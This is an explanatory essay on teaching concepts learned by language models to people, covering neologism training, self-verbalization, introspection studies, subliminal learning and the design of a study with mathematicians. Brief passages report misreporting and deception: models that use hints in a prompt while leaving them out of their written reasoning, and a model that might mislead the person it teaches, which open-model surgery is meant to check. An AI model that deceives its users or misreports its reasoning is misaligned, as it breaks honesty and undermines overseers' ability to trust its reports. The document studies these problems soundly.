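Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even though a long enough description in existing words may be able to convey any idea, because such a description would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", nobody could coin "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for having short names, but as they acknowledge, a neologism lets people refer to a concept concisely without ensuring that anyone understands it.

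### Adding one word to a model

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method in detail. It works as follows:

1. Freeze all the model's existing parameters.
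2. Add a new token, and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word.
3. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new word. Pair each question with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that is typical of the model.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the request makes the chosen responses more likely.
5. Use the word in ordinary prompts.

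Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

Training looks for the embedding, E, with the lowest average loss over the examples. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, p for the probability that the model now gives a response, and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for one example is:

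L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)) − (log p₀(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁻))]) − log σ(β[log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The first term falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training could lower this term by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell faster. The second term prevents this, because it falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely.

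Suppose β is 0.2, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are −60 and −40 before training and −45 and −50 afterwards. The chosen response was 20 behind and is now 5 ahead, a gain of 25. Multiplying by β gives 5, so the first term is −log σ(5), or 0.007. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 15, which gives 3 when multiplied by β, so the second term is −log σ(3), or 0.049. The total has fallen from 1.39 to about 0.06.

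Anyone reproducing the method should check the signs. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus before the original model's difference, which would make the first term about 3 in this example even though the model now prefers the right response. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) has the minus used above. The minus is standard, so the plus is probably a misprint.

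### How well the trained words work

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The concepts included short answers, flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of the word "like". A stronger model wrote the chosen responses. The researchers trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions.

They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

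gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) ÷ (training score − normal score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the short training answers averaged 90. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 54 words, which closed 105% of the gap. The average across all seven concepts was 92%. Only the word for long answers did badly, at 36%. With a simpler loss that only made the chosen responses more likely, the average was 70%.

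They also picked five concepts, such as references to islands or payments, at random from the text category of *AxBench*, the steering benchmark. On its scale from 0 to 2, the trained words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and plain English instructions scored between 1.72 and 1.92. The words did about as well as the instructions except on payments, where the word scored 1.54 and the instruction 1.72.

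Park and colleagues found a similar result with Mistral 7B, another open model. Their word for brevity cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and a plain instruction cut it to 55. Their word for child-friendly answers raised a judge's rating from 3.0 to 6.1 out of 10, but a plain instruction raised it to 6.9. With both words in one prompt, the child-friendliness rating was only 4.1, so separately trained words may not combine well.

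Another alternative is to show the model examples in the prompt. With ten examples, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on five of the concepts, compared with 101% for the trained words. But Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, closed 96% from examples alone, so a strong model may not need a trained word for concepts this simple.

### A word for something only a machine can measure

All these concepts are easy to describe in English, but the hardest concept that Hewitt and colleagues tried is not. They called a response "likely" if Gemini assigned it a clearly higher average probability than it assigned to a reference answer. A person reading two answers can't reliably tell which one Gemini assigns the higher probability.

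They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers, using examples that showed one, two or all three of these properties. When they asked for a likely answer, the trained word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When they asked for all three properties at once, the combined score was 0.48 for the trained words and 0.39 for the examples. The examples worked better for short answers, succeeding 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the trained word.

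The table shows what the trained words produced.

| Words in the request | Short answers | Answers with more numbers | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model learned part of the meaning of "likely" from short answers that were also likely. They say the model does not simply shorten its answers, because only 4% were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely. However, only 24% of those answers were likely, and asking for a short answer produced likely answers more often than asking for a likely one. Much of what the model learned about the word may therefore be brevity. It probably learned something else too, since adding the word to a request for numbers raised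 the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%.

An experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim came closer to a concept of the model's own. They had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, Gemma often refused to answer, and the average rating was 3.2. The word had captured some of Gemma's standard of quality, in which a refusal counts as a bad answer. But the researchers chose to ask about quality, so they started with a human concept.

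### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt and colleagues found that a model could often describe a word after training only on examples of its use. They call this self-verbalization. In the simplest version, they asked the model for a list of synonyms. In a longer version, they asked it 12 questions about the word, such as what kinds of response it describes, then had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction.

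To check a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. The table shows the share of the gap that each version closed.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
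| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but a good score does not prove that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers, an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, closed 127% of the gap. The training examples were answers with factual errors or other serious flaws. Gibberish is also wrong, so the description scored well without identifying what the examples had in common.

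The model may also deserve less credit for the descriptions than the scores suggest. Its answers to the 12 questions used the new word, so they often displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply noticed how often "like" appeared in the answers. Gemini could have noticed flattery in the same way. One of Gemma's answers called the style robotic and overly formal, but others were full of compliments, and Gemini's instruction told the model to begin with a compliment.

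Synonyms can also describe the word whose embedding was the starting point instead of the new concept. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Researchers could train the same word from several starting points and trust only the descriptions that recur.

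### A synonym that works only on machines

In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word, and one of them was "lack". It looked like a mistake, but they tested it by ending their questions with "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though that model had never seen the new word.

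When asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then added the instruction to repeat. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, "lack" captures the trained word's terse tone better than "single-sentence", because asking Gemma for a single sentence does not produce that tone.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They affect models the same way as the new word, but their meaning for people seems unrelated. Other examples are weaker. For instance, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

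Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym based on a false explanation, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The suggestion was still useful because Hewitt and colleagues tested its effect instead of judging the explanation. Some unusual words would probably shorten answers regardless of what the model had learned, so a set of random words would be a useful control. But not every word shortens answers, since "record", another of Gemma's synonyms, left the number of sentences almost unchanged.

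A description can therefore pass plug-in evaluation and still be useless for teaching people. Nobody would learn to write tersely from being told to give a "lack answer". A test on a student model could also be misleading, because "lack" worked even on a model not trained on the new word. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so using a model from another developer would be a stricter test, but even that would not show that people understand the description.

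An easy way to detect the problem is to have a person reword the description without changing its meaning. If "lack" works but "shortage" and "absence" do not, the effect depends on associations that people don't share. If several rewordings work, the effect probably comes from the meaning, and the description is worth showing to people.

### Joining the method to discovery

In all of this work, researchers chose the concept, or the property that defined it, before training a word for it, so the method names concepts rather than finding them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that researchers could also train a word on pairs of behaviours whose difference people don't yet understand, but no published work appears to have used this to discover a new concept.

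Later work has mostly changed how the word is trained. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) train the embedding on written definitions instead of examples. They took 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers, and replaced each occurrence of the term with a new token. When they told Llama 3.1 8B not to generate what the token stood for, its false answers to 1,000 trivia questions fell from 28.7% to 21.9%. But its correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because it declined to answer more often. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" had much the same effect. This method needs an existing definition, so it can't name an idea that nobody has described.

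*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) asks whether a model could extend its own vocabulary. Its example is a model with no concept of number that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. The paper leaves open whether the model would form the concept and keep a word for it to use later. The experiment in which networks failed to work out zero without examples is a reason to doubt that it would.

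A mathematics project could avoid this problem by finding the candidate first and then training a word for it. Each training pair would be two proofs of the same theorem, matched in length and style, with the candidate strongly active in the chosen proof but not in the rejected one. Researchers would then add the word to requests for new proofs and check whether it activates the candidate and whether Lean accepts more of the proofs.

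Suppose the model proves 400 of 1,000 unseen lemmas normally, 550 with the new word, and 520 with its own description of the word. The description provides (520 − 400) ÷ (550 − 400) = 80% of the new word's improvement. Researchers should also test a description of an unrelated word, because any extra advice might help. If the model proves 410 lemmas with the unrelated description, most of the improvement from the right description depends on its content.

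They should also try the simpler method of giving a strong model the same pairs of proofs and asking what distinguishes them. If its description is just as useful, training a word was unnecessary. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody knows when self-verbalization works, and suggests that it may work less well for concepts that depend less on particular words. A mathematical technique is probably such a concept.

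The model would also be able to read the word but not write it. Hewitt and colleagues prevented their model from writing new words, so a mathematician could use the word in a question but the model could not use it in its answer. Park and colleagues allowed their model to write new words, but it sometimes produced nonsense such as "Poornessily" when they asked about the word for child-friendly answers. They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which had hardly ever appeared in the responses the model trained on.

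### Learning through conversation

A description is the same for every reader, whereas a good teacher notices what each student has misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach people about themselves in this way. Agentic interpretability, as they define it, has three components:

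- Proactive assistance means that the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, instead of only answering questions.
- Multi-turn interaction means that understanding develops over an extended conversation.
- A mutual mental model means that the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person forms a better picture of how the model works.

The paper describes a hypothetical language-model version of AlphaZero teaching a player. The model detects that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, so it introduces a new word for a chess concept and sets puzzles at the right level. The player can ask questions, which the grandmasters in the chess study could not. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of this kind.

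*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a partial step towards putting concepts into words that a model and people can share. It lets people ask questions about a language model in a chat window, passes each question to a suitable interpretability tool, and explains the result. This makes existing tools easier to use, but the explanations come from outside tools rather than the model under study.

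Conversations are hard to evaluate because the learner's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. Suppose one mathematician asks for an example and another asks for a definition, so the model teaches them differently. If only the first learns the concept, the cause could be the model's teaching, the question each one asked or a difference in ability. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development and judging the final method by whether people can predict the concept in new cases or do better at a task.

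*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also argues that the result depends on the path a conversation takes, and that there are too many possible paths to test systematically. Kim and colleagues also suggest having the model write a report at the end of the conversation. As a partial remedy, researchers could give that report to mathematicians who did not take part. If those mathematicians learn the concept from it, the result no longer depends on one particular conversation.

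### When the model is uncooperative or mistaken

A model might also mislead the person it is teaching. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit a model that successfully deceives people, and that inspecting the model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. But they argue that most advanced models, as of June 2025, did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should use this period to learn from them. Anyone relying on this judgement should check that it still holds for the model they are using.

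They also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's activations while it explains what it is doing. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see inside it. But a confused model would also contradict itself, so inconsistency would not prove deception. The reason an explanation is false matters less for learning concepts, because researchers can test whether the explanation helps people with unseen cases.

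An honest model can still be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues say that models do not know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain the rules. They propose that the person and the model work out the reasons together. The person describes hypothetical cases, the model says how it would respond, and a pattern may emerge that neither could have stated at the start. This is sensible, but it relies on the model predicting its own behaviour correctly, so researchers should check some of its predictions by running the cases.

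### Whether models can report their own internal states

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. A model has privileged access if it knows something about its internal state that an outside observer couldn't learn from its behaviour. In one study, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another study, researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

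*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. It must also have some internal recognition of the state before describing it, so a state that simply causes the model to write "love" does not count.

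The main test is concept injection, in which researchers steer the model with a known concept vector and ask whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials, the model names or describes the concept. For example, after researchers injected the vector for text in capital letters, one model reported something overly intense and loud. The method shows that the report depends on the model's internal state, but the paper warns that self-reports are often inaccurate and that some are certainly made up.

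Injecting a concept may only make the model more likely to write related words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) controls for this by injecting a concept during the first part of a conversation and removing it before asking the question. The written conversation is the same with or without the injection, so it contains no clue. With some prompts, the responses and later activations still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper claims only that the model can use traces of the injection to answer, not that it can monitor itself in general.

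*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Two large open models could detect that something had been injected but could not identify it. They tended to guess concrete, positive and typical things, such as an apple. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its answer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the model's activations, and varied the position of the change, while keeping the visible text fixed. The model's reports changed accordingly. This supports a causal link between the activations and the reports, but the study examined only the first token of each answer, and its evidence that the model represents its own state is indirect.

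The tendency to guess familiar things would be a serious problem for finding new concepts. Most concepts in these experiments have ordinary names, so the model could have given the right answer. If a model guesses "apple" when it can't identify one of these, it may well say "induction" when the real idea has no name, and a mathematician would then dismiss a new technique as an old one. Before accepting a familiar answer, researchers should put it in a prompt and check whether it helps with the lemmas as much as the trained word does. If "use induction" adds 10 proofs and the trained word adds 150, the model's answer leaves out most of what the word does.

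## Teaching a concept to another model and then to people

A description may help only the model that wrote it, so researchers should try teaching the concept to a student model before teaching it to people. The student can attempt thousands of lemmas overnight, while a mathematician might manage a dozen in half a day.

### Choosing a student that fails

As in the chess study, the student model should lack the concept but have related skills. For a theorem-proving project, it should be able to write valid Lean and prove ordinary lemmas in the same area.

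Language models answer partly at random, so one failed attempt doesn't show that a student model lacks a concept. *TeachBench* (2026), a benchmark in which one model teaches another, also measures how often the student gets at least one right answer in 4, 16 or 64 attempts. It uses the 64-attempt score to estimate what the student could already do, and good teaching raises the student's single-attempt score toward that estimate. Such teaching is useful, but it may only bring out an ability the student already had.

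A student that proves a lemma in 1% of its attempts has a 47% chance of proving it at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) and a 95% chance in 300. Researchers could therefore restrict the test to lemmas that the student fails to prove in 300 attempts. Some of those failures will still be due to bad luck, so an untaught copy of the student should attempt the same lemmas again for comparison.

### Teaching with a written description

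Researchers can teach a student model by fine-tuning it (adjusting its parameters) on prototypes, as in the chess study. They can also put the prototypes in the prompt without changing its parameters, as Hewitt and colleagues did with examples of their new words. Or they can give the student only a written description.

*Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026) tested written guidance on student models whose parameters stayed fixed. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, solved training problems and wrote notes on the methods it had used. Each note contained advice and a trigger, which stated when to use the advice. The student saw a new problem and the list of triggers, picked the notes that looked useful, and then answered the problem in a fresh call that included only those notes.

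The students included Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from a different developer. The table shows their average scores over five runs on 119 problems that the teacher had not used for its notes.

| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku with notes | Qwen alone | Qwen with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.778 |
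| Competition mathematics | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Counting pieces of cut shapes | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Matching columns between tables | 0.498 | 0.675 | 0.408 | 0.671 |
| All problems | 0.580 | 0.651 | 0.730 | 0.800 |

The notes helped Haiku on two of four tasks, and most of Qwen's improvement came from one task. A large gap between teacher and student did not guarantee a large benefit. Haiku's largest gap was 39 points, in competition mathematics, and it did not improve there.

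Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that a note helps if it applies to many problems and supplies a step the student is missing. With the notes on cut shapes, Haiku traced the boundary of each region in 46% of its answers, up from 23%. In the word puzzles, the most popular note was to look for a hidden word that goes with all the others, but Haiku already did this in 87% of its answers without the note. The mathematics notes were new to Haiku but covered narrow topics, such as triangles inside circles, and Haiku picked none of them on 75% of runs.

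Researchers should expect the same difficulty in a mathematics project. A concept drawn from a few proofs may be real but too narrow to help with other lemmas, so they should check that proving the test lemmas requires the concept before they conclude that it can't be taught.

Short descriptions can also be worse than long ones. When a judge model removed notes as redundant, Haiku's average gain fell from 7 points to 4. Of the notes the judge removed, 38% contained a concrete example, compared with 16% of those it kept. A description of a new concept should probably include at least one worked example.

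Ozdayi and Wadhwa compared having the notes only with having no notes, so some of the improvement may come from having any advice at all, or from the extra step of considering which advice applies.

### Choosing examples that rule out other ideas

Whether the student is a model or a person, the examples need to separate the concept from similar ones. *Showing versus Doing* gives a standard formula for how a good teacher chooses them:

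P(teacher shows d) = P(learner infers h from d)^α ÷ Σ P(learner infers h from d′)^α

Here h is the concept, d is a set of examples, and the sum runs over all the sets the teacher could show. The number α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative set. When α is zero, the teacher picks a set at random.

The paper's example is the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit it, but the first also fits "the number 2". Suppose a learner infers "even numbers" with probability 0.1 from the first set and 0.9 from the second. If these are the only two choices, the teacher shows the second set 90% of the time when α is 1 and about 99% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82) when α is 2.

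The proofs that score highest on a candidate may be a poor choice by this standard. If they are all about graph colouring, a student will reasonably conclude that the lesson is about graph colouring. It would be better to choose proofs on varied topics and pair each with a similar proof in which the candidate is inactive.

### Why a student's gain may mislead

A student model may improve after studying good proofs simply because it had useful practice, not because it learned the concept. Researchers could test for this by fine-tuning one copy of the student on prototypes and another on random accepted proofs of the same length and topic, then comparing the two on unseen lemmas.

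| Teaching material | Lemmas that call for the concept | Other lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Random accepted proofs | 22% | 38% |
| Prototypes | 40% | 39% |

The prototypes raised the score on the concept's lemmas by 30 points, but random proofs alone raised it by 12, so the choice of examples accounts for at most 18 points. The scores on other lemmas are almost equal, which suggests that better practice material alone doesn't explain those 18 points, though it may explain part of the advantage in the chess study.

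Schut used another test of whether chess students learned something specific. For each of two concepts, Schut took a student trained on that concept and tested it on five concepts linked to it in the graph of related concepts and five that were not. The student's gain over one trained on random positions was significantly larger on the linked concepts. A mathematics project could run the same test with neighbouring techniques.

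The teaching material can also leak answers to the test. A prototype may prove a small result that almost completes a test lemma, or a description may mention a construction that works for only one of the test lemmas. Researchers should use closely related lemmas either all for teaching or all for testing, and finish the description before choosing the test lemmas.

One strange possibility is subliminal learning, reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. When they ask this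 student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that subliminal learning transfers a steering vector from teacher to student. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and fine-tuning the student on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the effect.

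When Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with random vectors, the student still learned them, although they meant nothing. So if researchers steer a theorem prover with a candidate and fine-tune a copy on its proofs, the copy's resemblance to the steered prover doesn't show that the candidate is a concept. Counting the proofs that Lean accepts is a better measure than agreement with the teacher.

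The effect is often fragile. Nief and colleagues gave a student model a preference for wolves, and it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one used in fine-tuning. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA.

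However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after fine-tuning all the parameters of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, which earlier experiments had suggested was impossible, though it was much weaker there. Among students that preferred the target animal more than any control student did, the median increase in preference was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, and 2.5 points between two families of models. But the largest increase with different weights and data order was 61 points.

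Tang and colleagues also made number sequences that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers and were otherwise random. In the Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40–92% of the original effect. A teacher's proofs could carry a similar signal in how often they use certain variable names or commands, and nobody reading the proofs for meaning would notice it.

These experiments transferred preferences and styles, not the ability to prove theorems, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain a large rise in accepted proofs. It could more easily explain a small rise, for example if the student picked up the teacher's habit of writing longer proofs. The chess students were earlier versions of their teacher and shared its starting weights. The control students also shared those weights, so comparing the two groups is fairer than using the raw gain.

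### Which student and which controls to use

The best student is a model from a different developer, with its parameters fixed, that reads a description reworded by a person. It should attempt the same lemmas with no help, with a few random accepted proofs, with an unrelated description of the same length, and with the real description. Researchers could add a fifth condition, using a description written from proofs that score highly on a random direction. If that description helps as much as the real one, the candidate contributed nothing.

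A written description is a stricter test than fine-tuning because the student model has only a few hundred words to learn from, and people can read all of them. Fine-tuning can change millions of parameters in response to anything the examples share, including formatting and hidden signals. It may also teach the student something that no person could learn from the same proofs. Having a person reword the description guards against machine-only synonyms, which are words such as "lack" that convey the concept to a model but not to people.

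A concept that fails the strict test isn't ruled out, since the grandmasters had no descriptions. Researchers could next put the prototypes in the prompt, and try fine-tuning last. A concept that helps only after fine-tuning is a poor candidate for expensive work with people, though it may be worth keeping for later.

People may also fail to learn a concept that another model has learned. Schut warns that teaching an AI system may differ from teaching a person. A model can hold a long proof in its context word for word, while a mathematician has to remember the important parts.

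### What people have learned from game-playing machines

The largest body of evidence on people learning from a superhuman machine comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of the moves, generating 58 billion counterfactual game patterns and comparing win rates.

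Players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Moves nobody had played before became more common and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The study covers a whole profession over decades, but it has no control group, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed to the improvement. A program also judged the moves, so players who memorised openings that programs rate highly would score well even without understanding them. The study does support the claim that experts can improve by studying a machine's choices, without anyone extracting concepts from its network. A study of concept teaching should therefore compare it with letting people read the machine's ordinary output.

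### Learning from a language model and relying on one

Go players compete without a computer, so any improvement in their games is their own. People who use a language model often have it available while they work, and may do worse without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without help. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor designed to guide the students largely prevented this harm.

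*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, while a control group worked alone. Both groups then did three more problems without help. The group that had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

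Part of that gap came from the rule for excluding participants. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak students from the control group but not weak students who got their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before the practice, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with 71% in the GPT-5 group and 77% in the control group. A study of new concepts should therefore exclude people only on the basis of what they did before the teaching began.

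How people used the model seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, people who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people chose how to use the model, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several other trials, with mixed results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (Shen and Tamkin). Students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later (Barcaui). But in a trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained after a week (Contractor and Reyes).

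The evidence closest to a mathematics project concerns students learning to write proofs. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that access to an AI tutor raised their homework scores by 2.7 points, but not their exam scores. Working mathematicians may use a tutor differently, but even experienced people may lose skill when they rely on AI. In an observational study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the hospitals could explain some or all of the fall.

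Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and concluded that language models can help people learn, depending on how the teaching is structured and how much the learner engages. They found little evidence on whether the learning lasts or carries over to new kinds of problem. Both would matter for a new concept, which is only worth having if people can use it later on their own problems.

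### A study with mathematicians

Suppose a theorem prover has yielded two concepts, A and B, that both passed the student test. The participants are mathematicians who have published on the relevant kind of combinatorics. A study could run as follows:

1. Everyone attempts 12 lemmas without AI, six that call for A and six that call for B.
2. A random half of the group studies A and the other half studies B. Both halves spend the same time, read a description of the same length, and try each practice lemma before seeing the prover's proof.
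3. Everyone attempts 12 new lemmas without AI, again six of each kind.
4. Everyone attempts 12 more a month later.

Each half serves as the control group for the other. If the mathematicians who studied A improve more on A's lemmas, and those who studied B improve more on B's, general practice can't be the explanation. Another group could spend the same time reading the prover's ordinary proofs. This would show whether extracting a concept adds anything to what people can learn on their own, as Go players seem to have done.

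People can improve a lot through practice, even without a teacher. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people solved logic puzzles for under an hour. Those who never asked for AI help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute, a rise of 90%. Without a control group, researchers could easily credit a gain like this to a tutor.

*StudentBench* (2026), a large study, found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. But nobody in the study practised alone, so the result doesn't show how much either kind of tutor added. The study also measured only immediate gains.

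The lemmas used before and after the teaching have to be equally hard. Researchers shouldn't rely on a language model to judge this. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reports on a study in which more than 20 models were poor judges of how hard exam questions would be for people. It is safer to try the lemmas on a few mathematicians outside the study, divide them into three sets of similar difficulty, and rotate the sets so that each appears equally often at each stage.

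Grading is harder than in chess. Lean can confirm beforehand that every lemma is provable, but many mathematicians don't write Lean. If an AI system translated their proofs, it might repair a gap without anyone noticing. Specialists who don't know what each participant studied could grade the proofs instead. They should accept any valid proof, whether or not it uses the concept, because the aim is to help people prove things rather than imitate the prover.

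Participants should also write down what they considered. Schut reports that after the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. These answers counted as failures, although the players may have learned part of the idea.

The month's delay lets researchers distinguish a lasting skill from a fresh memory of the examples. But participants might discuss the lemmas or read about the concept during that month, so researchers should ask them not to and check at the end whether they did. At 20 minutes per lemma, the three tests would take each person 12 hours, plus the time for teaching. This is a lot of time to ask for, though every participant would learn something that may be new to the field.

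### How many people the study needs

The pooled score in the grandmaster study rose from 25% to 46%. Suppose a study with separate taught and control groups has to detect a difference of that size. The usual formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.46, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.436 ÷ 0.044, which rounds up to 78 answers per group.

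That figure assumes that every answer is independent. Answers from one person are not, because a strong mathematician will tend to get most of them right. If each person gives m answers, and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between people, the number of answers has to be multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, 24% of the variation in adjusted homework scores came from stable differences between students. This makes 0.24 a reasonable first guess for ρ, although homework scores are not the same as right or wrong answers. With 12 answers per person, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.24 = 3.64. Each group then needs 284 answers, which means 24 people per group, or 48 in total.

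Adding lemmas does little to reduce the number of people needed. Doubling the lemmas to 24 per person would reduce each group only from 24 people to 22, and even with unlimited lemmas, each group would need 19. Adjusting for scores from before the teaching helps more. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, the adjustment cuts each group by a quarter, from 24 people to 18.

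The more serious problem is that the control group will probably improve too. If practice alone raises that group's score from 25% to 35%, the study has to detect a difference between 35% and 46%. This takes 309 independent answers per group, or 94 people with 12 answers each. There may not be 188 mathematicians in the world who work on the chosen problems and have time to take part.

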